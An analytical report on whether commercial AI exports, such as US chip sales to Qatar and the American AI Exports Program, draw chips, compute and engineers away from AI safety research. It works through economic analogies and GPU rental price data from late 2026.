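# Do commercial AI exports draw staff and computing power away from safety research?

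## What counts as an AI export and what safety research runs on

AI exports are AI chips, computing time, access to models and complete AI systems sold to foreign governments and firms. AI safety research is work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Both need specialised chips, people who know how to use them, and money. Sales abroad could leave fewer chips and staff for safety research, or bring in income that pays for more of it.

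In this report, compute means the computing power developers need to train, study and run AI models. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful and includes training new models. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it reaches its answers), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and safeguards (filters and monitors that block misuse). Capability and safety research overlap. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell.

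### Four kinds of export

The clearest example of an AI export is a shipment of chips. On 23 November 2026 the US government agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, a trade worth tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allots up to 100,000 of them to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's new term for AI.) These are limits on what the department will license, and fewer chips may be delivered. The split matters because a US company can still use the chips in its Qatari data centre for an American laboratory's work, whereas QAI decides how its own chips are used.

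A chip is a rival resource, meaning one user cannot use it while another does. Its design is not rival, because a manufacturer can reuse it for every unit, but each unit needs its own silicon, electricity and high-bandwidth memory. This is the stacked memory that AI chips require, and it has three main manufacturers.

The owner of a data centre can also keep the chips and rent out time on them, usually by the GPU-hour (one AI chip for one hour). The customer may be in another country. US regulators have begun to control this trade too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and certain other countries. An hour rented to one customer is unavailable to anyone else, just as a chip sold to one customer is, but the loss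 is easier to reverse. When the lease ends, the owner can rent the chip to somebody else, while a chip shipped abroad is usually gone for its working life.

A company can export compute without being American or making chips. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, buys its hardware from US firms. Cisco (2026), which supplies its networking equipment, announced in August that a system of AMD's MI355X chips had gone live in Saudi Arabia and was serving HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". HUMAIN therefore imports chips and exports compute. The Korean journalist 황 (2026), in *AMD, 앤트로픽과 2GW AI 인프라 구축⋯美 슈퍼컴퓨터 시장도 확대*, reported in July that Anthropic, the US laboratory that makes the Claude models and employs safety researchers, already runs MI355X chips and plans to add more, both to train Claude and to serve it. Each MI355X installed in Saudi Arabia leaves one fewer for Anthropic,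 unless AMD can supply another.

Selling access to a model uses computing power for inference. The model itself is a file of numbers, its weights, which can be copied for almost nothing, so a laboratory that sells access to a foreign bank still has the whole model for its own researchers. But each answer occupies chips for a moment, and the laboratory needs enough serving compute (the compute it spends on inference for customers) to handle busy hours. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that the software company Salesforce had given every staff role a monthly budget of AI tokens, the units of text by which firms meter the use of models. A cap on a company's own staff is not evidence about exports, but it does show that inference is expensive enough to ration.

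If the seller instead hands over the weights, or publishes them for anyone to download as an "open-weight" model, the customer supplies the chips and the seller doesn't use its own compute to serve the model. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule on remote access also removed a US export control on model weights.

A complete system for a foreign government can draw on both chips and inference, and it also takes a lot of engineers' time. Engineers have to adapt the model to the local language and records, connect it to a ministry's software, secure it and train the staff. They can reuse code from one ministry at the next with little extra work, but the months they spend on one project are unavailable for another, just as a chip's hours are. A company also cannot order additional experienced engineers the way it orders chips.

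### The American AI Exports Program

The main example of a state promoting these sales is the American AI Exports Program. In Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to set up the program to preserve American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries. The department's request for public comment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists the federal support available to the chosen exports under the order, including direct loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

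The programme deals in full-stack export packages, which bundle everything a buyer needs into one offer. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies for proposals between 1 April and 30 June 2026 and set out five layers that each package must cover:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers and cloud services;
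2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care, education or government administration.

US content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. Local partners in the buyer's country may handle deployment, integration, training and maintenance, so the exporter's own staff need not do all the engineering. Spending on the security layer could also fund some work on safeguards, though the notice describes the layer mostly as cybersecurity, which protects a system from intruders but does little about harm the system itself might cause.

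The department designates every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, without ranking proposals or capping their number. Officials weigh compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security, and the design of the package's cybersecurity. That list does not include the supply of chips or engineers for domestic research, although "national interest" is broad enough for officials to consider it.

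The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications by the close of the window. On 16 November the department designated the first 33 consortia under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium. Stan describes the package from one of them, Salesforce, as a cloud platform with data management and AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and those of other firms. Serving its foreign customers would mostly require computing power for inference and engineers' time, a different demand from supplying 100,000 chips for QAI.

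A second route opened on 30 November for consortia that form around a single deal. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) had announced this type of consortium in March. It needs to supply only the layers that the deal calls for.

A designated package goes on a "menu" that US officials present to foreign buyers. Its members may receive introductions to foreign governments, priority in the review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The law firm Pillsbury gives the example of ExportAI, an initiative the US Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee any of this support, a licence, or a buyer.

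Designating a consortium therefore diverts no chips or engineers until that consortium makes a sale. The number 33 is a poor guide to how many will be diverted, since one consortium may equip a national data centre and another may sell nothing. The programme affects safety research to the extent that cheap credit, diplomatic help and faster licences lead to sales that would otherwise have failed or come later.

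### Who does safety research, and with what

Four types of organisation do most AI safety research. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Governments run institutes that test models, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute. University groups publish much of the open research. Non-profits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do unaided, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may not be trustworthy. All four types need skilled staff, but they differ in who funds them, where they get computing power and which models they can study.

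| Who | Money | Compute | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | Sales revenue and investors' capital | A share of the company's own or leased chips | Full, including weights and unreleased models |
| Government institutes | Public budgets | Public machines and rented compute | Agreements with companies, sometimes before release |
| University groups | Grants and university funds | Campus clusters, public machines, rented GPU-hours | Open-weight models and paid access |
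| Non-profits | Mostly donations | Rented compute and credits from companies | Paid access, open-weight models, some special agreements |

The resources that safety research needs also depend on the kind of research. An evaluation may need only a large number of answers from a model, which a researcher can often get through paid access. Interpretability research usually requires the model's weights, because the researcher has to record what happens inside the model as it runs. Testing a new alignment method can require retraining a model, perhaps several times, and larger models take more compute to retrain.

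Exports affect a university group mainly through the price of compute. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has $60,000 and a GPU-hour costs $2. It can buy 30,000 GPU-hours. If foreign demand raises the price to $2.50, it can buy only 24,000, and has to drop a fifth of its experiments or run smaller ones. The group gets none of the seller's profit to offset the loss. Open-weight models protect it somewhat, because foreign downloads don't reduce its access to them, but it still needs chips to run them.

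A safety team inside a laboratory seldom pays the market price of a GPU-hour directly. Managers give it a share of the company's compute, for which it competes with the teams that train the next model and serve customers. A large foreign contract can shrink the safety team's share even if the market price stays the same, or it can increase the company's budget and the team's with it, depending on what managers decide. The contract may also take the team's engineers away from safety research for a few months to work on a customer's problem, and a compute budget would not record that lost time.

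### Two opposed claims

In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, mapped the debate over US AI exports from dozens of interviews. The safety worry it identified is that if exports help more countries to build advanced AI, each will feel more pressure to cut corners and will leave less room for testing and research. A laboratory could feel that pressure without losing any staff or chips. Whether exports draw resources away from safety research depends on different facts. These are how far producers respond to foreign orders by making more (the supply response) and what a chip or an engineer would have done at home without the export (the counterfactual use).

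One argument that exports drain safety research starts with the supply of chips. New production lines take years to build, so the number of advanced chips is close to fixed over a year or two, and a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to others. Export revenue is little help in that period, because spending more on the same supply only raises prices. Buyers with fixed budgets, including most universities and non-profits, then drop out. Safety research is also at a disadvantage inside AI laboratories, because a foreign ministry with a contract can complain about slow service, while an interpretability experiment can always be postponed. Public credit and diplomatic backing add sales that the market alone would not have produced. The Carnegie Endowment reasoned similarly in 2024 that China was unlikely to export many advanced chips because it could not make enough for itself. Chinese firms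 have still sold some technology abroad despite scarcity at home. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* describes Huawei and others as expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, though Huawei sells much besides AI chips.

Those who think exports finance safety research point out that company safety teams depend on revenue and on investors who expect it, and that the models they study cost a great deal to train. Foreign customers help to cover that cost, and serving them doesn't use up the model, because it can be copied. Foreign orders and capital also help to pay for new factories and data centres. The Carnegie Endowment found that US technology companies were looking to partnerships abroad for capital, land and energy that they were short of. A chip kept at home would most likely go to a domestic customer or a capability team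 rather than to safety research, so on this view a halt to exports would leave safety researchers with the same small share of a smaller total.

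## When an export takes resources from work at home

An export takes resources from safety research only if the chips, staff or money it uses would otherwise have gone there. Economists start from opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose a laboratory sends ten engineers to a foreign ministry for six months. The ministry's fee covers their salaries, so the laboratory's accounts show no loss. But the accounts leave out the opportunity cost, which is the most valuable other work the engineers could have done in that time.

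The counterfactual use of the engineers' time is what they would have done without the ministry's contract, which is often not the most valuable thing they could have done. They could have built monitors that catch misuse of the laboratory's models, but their manager might have put them on a product for a domestic bank instead. In that case, the contract took nothing from safety research, however useful the monitors would have been. If the engineers would have sat idle, the contract didn't take them away from any other work.

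A resource can also grow to meet the new demand. If a foreign buyer orders 1,000 chips and the manufacturer makes 700 more than it otherwise would have, other buyers get 300 fewer. The supply response is then 0.7, and the crowding out is 300 chips. Nobody has to decide who loses them, because the price rises until some buyers give up, or the manufacturer makes some wait longer.

### A formula for the net effect

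One line of arithmetic combines these ideas with the possibility that export profits pay for safety research. The formula is this report's own and does not come from a published study:

change in safety resources = −E(1 − r)a + πm

- E is the value of the resource that the export uses.
- r is the supply response, the share of E that new production or hiring replaces.
- a is the share of the freed resource that would have gone to safety research without the export.
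- π is the profit the export brings in.
- m is the share of each extra dollar of profit that the exporter spends on safety research.

Suppose a hypothetical export uses $100 million of compute and new production replaces half of it, so other users lose $50 million of compute. If 4 percent of that would have gone to safety research, safety research loses $2 million. The exporter makes a profit of $50 million and spends 2 percent of it on safety research, which adds $1 million and leaves a net loss of $1 million. If the exporter spent 4 percent of its profit, the gain would equal the loss, and above 4 percent the export would leave safety research better off.

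The result also depends heavily on r. The table keeps the other four numbers fixed.

| Supply response (r) | Lost to crowding out | Gained from profit | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4m | $1m | −$3m |
| 0.5 | $2m | $1m | −$1m |
| 0.75 | $1m | $1m | 0 |
| 1 | $0 | $1m | +$1m |

All of these numbers are invented; the sections on chip prices, laboratory budgets, staff and funding take up the measured ones.

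Both a and m describe what happens to the next chip or the next dollar, which can differ from the average. A laboratory that devotes 4 percent of its compute to safety research might give every additional chip to its customers, in which case a would be zero. If a laboratory has promised its safety team a fixed share of all compute, a would equal that share.

The profit should also count only what the company would not have earned without the export. A manufacturer with a queue of buyers at home could have sold many of the same chips there. In the example, half the chips would have gone to other buyers. If those buyers would have paid the same price, only $25 million of the $50 million is extra profit. The gain to safety research falls to $500,000, the net loss grows to $1.5 million, and the exporter would have to spend 8 percent of the extra profit on safety research to bring the net loss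 to zero.

The formula also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. A chip manufacturer may profit while a university group loses compute. If the manufacturer gives nothing to universities, the group is worse off even when the total is positive. The export may push up the price of compute, so that a dollar gained buys less than a dollar lost would have. The formula also leaves out any safety research that the foreign buyer does with the chips.

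### Why supply responds slowly

In the months after an order, r is close to zero for advanced chips. A manufacturer already running at full capacity cannot produce more until it has more production lines, high-bandwidth memory and trained staff. Over several years, the manufacturer and its suppliers can build more lines, and r rises.

Staffing works similarly. A laboratory can fill a vacancy within weeks by hiring an engineer from a competitor, but this adds nobody to the field. In the formula, that hire counts as crowding out even though the laboratory's headcount has grown. The field gains staff when people train for the work or move into it from another field, which takes longer.

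Advance notice helps because producers can start to expand before delivery is due. The US licences for Qatar run through 2028, which gives manufacturers up to two years to prepare. But they will invest only if they expect orders, and a licence does not require anyone to buy.

The same export can therefore reduce safety research in its first year and increase it by its fifth. The early loss may still matter more, because a researcher who could not test a model before its release can no longer do so when compute becomes plentiful three years later.

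### Spanish manufacturers in a slump

Economists can measure whether foreign and domestic customers compete for a company's output. In the standard model of exporting, they do not. Under its assumption that a firm can make one more unit at the same cost as the last, an order from abroad has no effect on what the firm sells at home, so r is 1 in the formula.

*Venting Out* (Almunia, Antràs and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on Spanish manufacturers. Spain's domestic demand collapsed after 2008, yet its goods exports grew by about 31 percent between 2009 and 2013. The paper compared 8,009 firms that had exported in both the boom of 2002 to 2008 and the slump of 2009 to 2013, to see whether those that lost more sales at home gained more abroad.

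Simply comparing a firm's home sales with its exports understates the link, because a firm that becomes more productive sells more both at home and abroad. The economists needed to isolate falls in home demand that were unrelated to the firm's own costs. They used the number of vehicles per person in the firm's municipality, since households buy fewer cars when their income drops. A second version used vehicles in all the other municipalities, weighted by their population and distance from the firm. Both versions excluded car makers.

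For each 1 percent drop in a firm's home sales caused by falling demand, its exports rose by 1.3 percent on the first measure and 1.6 percent on the second. The plain comparison gave only 0.3 percent. A different method of estimating productivity lowered the 1.6 percent to about 1.1, so the exact size is uncertain, but the direction of the effect stayed the same in a long series of checks.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because most of the firms sold mainly at home. The median exporter earned 16.2 percent of its sales abroad. For every €1,000 of total sales, such a firm lost €8.38 when its home sales fell by 1 percent, and the fall led to about €2.60 of new exports, which offset a little under a third of the loss.

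Almunia and colleagues attribute the result to inputs that a firm cannot change quickly, such as machinery and permanent staff. With those fixed, each extra unit needs more overtime, temporary labour and materials than the one before. When home orders fell, the cost of the next unit fell too, and firms could sell it abroad more cheaply. Under one assumption about how readily customers switch between producers, the estimates imply that increasing output by 10 percent raises the cost of the next unit by about 9 percent. The economists calculate that the fall in home demand accounts for about half of these firms' export growth.

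Shared capacity also links markets in AI when the same chip production line or team of engineers serves both. The link in Spain showed up in averages over five and seven years, which is a reason not to assume that r reaches 1 quickly.

Spanish factories, however, had spare capacity because their home customers had stopped buying, so exporting took little away from other production. Adam Smith described this kind of trade in 1776, and later economists called it "vent for surplus". A chip manufacturer with a waiting list has no such spare capacity. For AI, the question is instead whether a rise in exports reduces supply at home, and the evidence from other industries conflicts. In an earlier study, Berman, Berthou and Héricourt found that French firms whose exports grew between 1995 and 2001 also sold more at home. When Almunia and colleagues applied the same method to Spanish data for 2002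 to 2007, most versions of the analysis showed home sales falling as exports rose.

The two studies give evidence about how much an export crowds out in total, E(1 − r). They don't show which domestic customers lose out, or how much of that total would have gone to research.

### French exporters and their patents

The other half of the formula is the money that exports bring to research. Its closest parallel is in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (2022). Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues matched the customs and tax records of French manufacturers to patents for 1994 to 2012 to see whether firms invent more when foreign demand for their products grows.

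Exports and inventions go together for several reasons. An invention can win a firm foreign customers, and a good new manager can improve both. To isolate the effect of demand, the economists recorded which products each firm sold to which countries in its first year of exporting, then tracked how much of those products the same countries imported from everywhere except France. If Germany began to import more pumps from countries other than France, a French firm that had always sold pumps to Germany probably faced more demand too, regardless of any changes within the firm.

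When export demand grew, sales and employment rose almost at once, but patents took two to five years to increase. Aghion and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in export demand led to 62 to 171 additional patents on new inventions, depending on the statistical model. The firms in the sample filed about 7,600 such patents over a comparable period, so the increase was between 0.8 and 2.2 percent, though the higher estimate is much less precise.

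Nearly all of the increase in patents came from firms whose productivity was above the median for their industry. Less productive firms gained sales and staff just as quickly but showed no clear rise in patents. The economists offer a model that would produce this pattern. An invention that saves €1 per unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units, so a larger market gives every firm a reason to invent. But it also attracts competitors, who take sales mainly from weaker firms and leave them less reason to invest. The paper shows that the data fit this account but does not test it against others.

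These results give some support to the view that exports finance safety research. Foreign demand led productive French firms to invent more, and the leading AI laboratories resemble those firms more than the weak ones. But the patents came years after the sales, while crowding out is worst in the first months.

Patents are also weak evidence about safety research, because firms patent what they expect to sell or use in production. Some safety research has similar commercial value. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is worth more with each added customer. Research into whether a model might deceive its own developers has a much weaker link to sales, and a laboratory could raise its total research budget without spending any more on it. The French results therefore suggest that exports increase research in general, but they cannot provide a value for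 m.

These results also provide little evidence on whether the country had more engineers overall, because the economists compared firms within the same industry and year. If a firm met foreign demand by hiring from another firm in its industry, the data would show it growing even though the industry had no more staff than before.

### Natural gas and prices at home

Government analysts have studied the effect of exports on domestic buyers in most detail for natural gas. American companies cool the gas to a liquid, ship it and sell it abroad as liquefied natural gas (LNG). When the buyer's country has no suitable free trade agreement with the United States, the U.S. Department of Energy reviews whether the exports are in the public interest. To inform those reviews, it commissioned *Energy, Economic, and Environmental Assessment of U.S. LNG Exports* (2024), which models exports and domestic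 prices up to 2050.

In one scenario, gas exports grow from 23.7 billion cubic feet a day, the capacity operating or under construction at the end of 2023, to 56.3 billion in 2050. S&P Global reported that the wholesale price in 2050 would then be $4.62 per million British thermal units (a measure of the gas's energy) instead of $3.53. The increase is about 31 percent, or 3 cents for each additional billion cubic feet a day. The average household would pay up to $122.54 more a year for gas and electricity.

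Jennifer Granholm, then energy secretary, said in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm* that gas exports create wealth for the owners of export facilities and jobs in the gas industry, while households, farmers and heavy industry face higher prices.

Axios' *Energy Department finds gas exports harm climate, raise prices* (2024) reported that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby allied with the gas industry, called the Energy Department's method questionable and preferred a study it had paid S&P Global to conduct. According to E&E News' *DOE study leaves path for Trump to ramp up LNG exports*, the S&P study projected that exports would be 29 billion cubic feet a day in 2040 and that wholesale prices would rise only 3 percent above 2025 levels.

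The two studies disagree less about prices than they seem to. At the department's rate of 3 cents per billion cubic feet, export growth from 23.7 to 29 billion would raise the price by about 16 cents, or 4.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies start from different years, but most of the gap seems to come from their different forecasts of US gas exports. Some gas experts told E&E News that the country would struggle to reach the department's volumes.

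Gas models also estimate the supply response. ICF (2013), a consultancy working for the American Petroleum Institute, projected where the gas for new exports would come from. For every 100 units exported, American producers would supply 79 to 88 more, domestic users would consume 21 to 27 less, and changes in pipeline trade with Canada and Mexico would cover 7 or 8. The total exceeds 100 because processing, transport and liquefaction burn some of the gas. New production therefore covers roughly 70 to 75 percent of all the gas used. Another export study, reported in Petroleum News, similarly projected that increased production would supply about 80 percent of additional exports. Both figures are projections, and the industry that paid for ICF's had an interest in a high figure.

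An r of 0.75 is the break-even point in the invented example above, but there is little reason to expect the same value for chips within a few years. The gas projections cover a decade or more. Many companies can drill new wells, while only a few can make high-bandwidth memory. Unlike gas, which is burned once, a chip works for years, so selling one abroad takes away several years of computing.

The costs do fall on buyers in the same way as with gas, and a university group that rents GPU-hours is in the position of a household that heats with it. A useful measure for AI, similar to the department's 3 cents per billion cubic feet, would be the rise in the price of a GPU-hour for every 100,000 chips sold abroad.

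An estimate of that kind would not settle whether the exports should go ahead. In May 2025, under a new administration, the same department completed the study and presented it as clearing the way for more exports (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Finalizes 2024 LNG Export Study*, 2025). But officials who review gas exports at least have a forecast of the domestic cost, while the American AI Exports Program's published criteria do not require one.

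### Submarines for Australia

Sometimes the foreign buyer pays to expand the supply. Under AUKUS, a defence pact with Britain and the United States, Australia plans to buy three to five American Virginia-class attack submarines from the early 2030s. The US Navy has fewer of these submarines than it wants, and the shipyards are behind schedule. They have built about 1.2 boats a year since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, against a goal of two for the Navy alone. To replace the boats sold to Australia as well, they would need to build about 2.33 a year.

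Australia has agreed to contribute about $3 billion to the American submarine industry, on top of the price of the boats, and made a first payment of $500 million in early 2025. The money is meant to raise r. If production stays at 1.2 a year, r is zero and every boat sold leaves the Navy with one fewer. If it reaches 2.33, the extra third of a boat a year would replace three submarines in nine years. Money alone cannot get the yards to that rate quickly, because they also lack trained workers and parts from suppliers.

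A foreign buyer of AI chips could similarly pay in advance for a memory plant or data centre that also serves American users. The submarine case suggests that such a payment does little for the first few years if skilled workers are the bottleneck.

The Congressional Research Service has also described an alternative in which the United States keeps the submarines and operates them from Australian bases, while Australia spends its money on other forces. The chips that US companies will operate in Qatar are similar because an American laboratory can still use them.

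A submarine fleet is easier to protect from being crowded out by exports than AI safety research is. The US Navy has stated how many submarines it needs, and US law requires the president to certify before a transfer that the transfer will not degrade the country's undersea capabilities. No government has set a required number of chips or engineers for AI safety research, so officials would have no target for measuring a shortfall.

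## Chip exports and the price of compute for other buyers

If foreign chip orders affect safety groups that rent their compute, they do so by raising the price per GPU-hour. Several firms now publish those prices, and a change in US export rules in November 2026 offers a rough test of how much foreign demand affects them.

### From a foreign order to a research budget

Suppose QAI, the Qatari company, orders 50,000 B300s. The B300 is the top chip in the Blackwell generation from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes its processors and mounts them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a common base, a step known as advanced packaging. Nvidia usually books this production, and buys the memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, many months before delivery. Those bookings largely fix how many chips Nvidia can ship in a given quarter, so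 a late order from Qatar changes who receives the chips but not how many Nvidia ships.

Most of the displaced buyers wait. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that in November a new B300 order took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. If Nvidia shipped 100,000 B300s a month (an invented figure), the Qatari order would delay every order behind it by about two weeks.

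Some of those waiting are cloud companies that planned to rent the chips out. With fewer chips to offer, they can charge more, and small customers, such as university groups and non-profits that rent compute, have paid the most. Small customers were paying about $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for SpaceX's Blackwell chips until SpaceX cut the price to between $10 and $12 in November, according to tracking by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The new price is roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large volumes, so before the cut a small customer paid about a quarter to a half more than they did for the same chip.

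A group with a fixed-price contract doesn't pay higher market prices until it renews, but the increase can then be large. The Mumbai cloud provider Neysa told Mint (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*) that customers renewing one-year contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, face increases of 50 to 70 percent. Many of its customers now sign for at least three years to avoid such increases. A research group whose grant ends in two years can't easily do that, so it is more exposed to the current price.

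### Memory, packaging or electricity

The stock of AI chips has grown quickly, which might suggest that producers can fill foreign orders without trouble. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports a comparison by the research organisation Epoch AI of all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. Their combined peak speed rose 2.6-fold, and their capacity to serve AI agents rose 4.6-fold. The second figure is higher because it accounts for memory, which matters a great deal when a model has to keep track of a long history of work.

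But the supply response (r) can be close to zero even when output grows fast, because r measures only the extra production that an export causes. If Nvidia would have used every stack of memory it could buy even without the order from Qatar, the order causes no extra production that year, even if total output doubles. Rents also rose steeply over much of this period, so demand must have grown faster than supply.

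A memory shortage is the most likely reason for a low r. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed everything it could make in 2026. As long as memory limits chip production, a chip for Qatar uses memory that would have gone into a chip for someone else. A packaging shortage would have the same effect, but the displacement should end sooner because TSMC can usually add packaging lines faster than a memory company can build a plant.

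But when the bottleneck is electricity rather than chips, selling a chip abroad takes almost no compute away from American users. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he was no longer short of chips and had some in stock with no powered buildings to plug them into. An export could even increase the compute available to American users, if a US company finds power for the chip in Qatar and rents it to an American laboratory.

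Two qualifications apply. First, a data centre that is short of power still gains from replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt, so exporting the new chips may prevent an upgrade. Second, buyers face different limits, and a university with a powered machine room but no chips to put in it loses from the export even when Microsoft does not.

In late 2026, the newest chips still seem scarcer than places to install them. Mint reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that demand still exceeded supply. Waits run up to 40 weeks, which few buyers would accept for a part they could not install. Neither fact shows whether memory or packaging is limiting supply, and Nvidia has an interest in describing its products as scarce.

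The main limit on computing power may soon shift from chips to electricity and data centre space. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the AI servers that manufacturers expect to ship. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) describes an industry worry that chip supply could grow faster than data centres can put the chips to use. If that happens, the argument that chip exports crowd out research at home will be much weaker, at least for exports to countries with spare electricity.

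### The November rule as a natural experiment

The US rule of 16 November 2026 on overseas data centres was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some buyers and not others. The rule made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad, for national security reasons unrelated to the price of compute. If those firms had been competing with other buyers for the same chips, rental prices should have fallen outside China after the rule and risen inside it.

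Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts the threshold for needing a licence at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export law, across one data centre or a linked group of them. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

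Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for exports to five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion. Stan lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

Rents for B300 chips fell, as the theory predicts. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, in The Business Times, cites a rent index published by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity. The index fell 7 percent in under a month, from $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, though it was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips)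 had lost Chinese customers and were trying to place the spare capacity in the United States, but he would not name any sellers or buyers. Mint reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, and that the president of one marketplace, GPU Mart, attributed the increase in listings directly to the rule.

One reseller said rents for B300 servers in China had risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, according to South China Morning Post figures in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). A server with eight of the chips cost about $3 million there, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. That gap gives some idea of how hard Chinese firms would bid against American ones if they could buy freely, but it exaggerates their demand because a grey-market price includes the cost and risk of smuggling. Most of the rise in the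 Chinese server price came before November, and the price had been level for a few weeks, so the new rule explains little of it.

### Problems with the timing

Jain himself said that prices had already fallen during October. Ornn, another index provider, also found an early peak, using the prices of completed deals. SpaceX资讯 gives the size of each fall, from which one can estimate the peaks.

| Index and chip | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Late November | Change |
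|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Compute, B300 | $7.72 (end of October) | $7.19 | −7% |
| Ornn, B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | −24% |
| Ornn, B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | −8.8% |
| Ornn, H200 | about $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | −16% |

The B200 is another Blackwell chip, and the H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation. In Ornn's data, prices for all three chips peaked before the government released the rule, and the B300's price peaked a month before. Traders may have expected a rule like this, but it seems unlikely that they anticipated it a month ahead and were still renting to Chinese customers when it arrived.

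Part of the explanation may be that Nvidia acted before the government. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas partners. B200 and H200 prices peaked within two days of that report. If Nvidia's curbs pushed Chinese renters out of the market, they were an earlier test of the same theory as the government's rule. But they do not easily explain why B300 prices peaked in mid-October, weeks before the report.

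In the same weeks, SpaceX cut its prices for small clusters of the same chips. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from the company and wanted more. SpaceX was already offering H200 time for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, well below the going rate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unsettled the market further when he resigned after a scandal involving alleged chip smuggling and returned 11 days later.

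Analysts also disagree about what SpaceX's price cut means. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports New Street Research's view that SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices into line with large customers'. The article also names the US export curbs as a source of spare capacity in Asia, so SpaceX may have been responding partly to the curbs.

The indexes also differ in their price levels. In the same week of November, a B300 cost $7.19 an hour on Liquid Compute's index and $10.87 on Ornn's. Index providers collect data on different kinds of deals. For example, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an index built by surveying cloud companies and their customers, with separate prices for contracts that last from a month to five years. Tracking one index over time is therefore more informative than comparing two, and a 7 percent fall on a single start-up's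 index is weak evidence by itself.

### Prices after 24 November

In the last week of November, the rental price of the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, while prices rose 4.7 percent for the B200, 2.1 percent for the H100 and 14.7 percent for the H200, according to an unnamed benchmark in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A general drop in demand would have lowered all four prices. A release of chips from data centres in Asia would mainly lower the B300's price, since B300s made up much of what sellers were offering. EconoTimes suggests, only as a possible explanation, that buyers expected the supply of B300s to improve.

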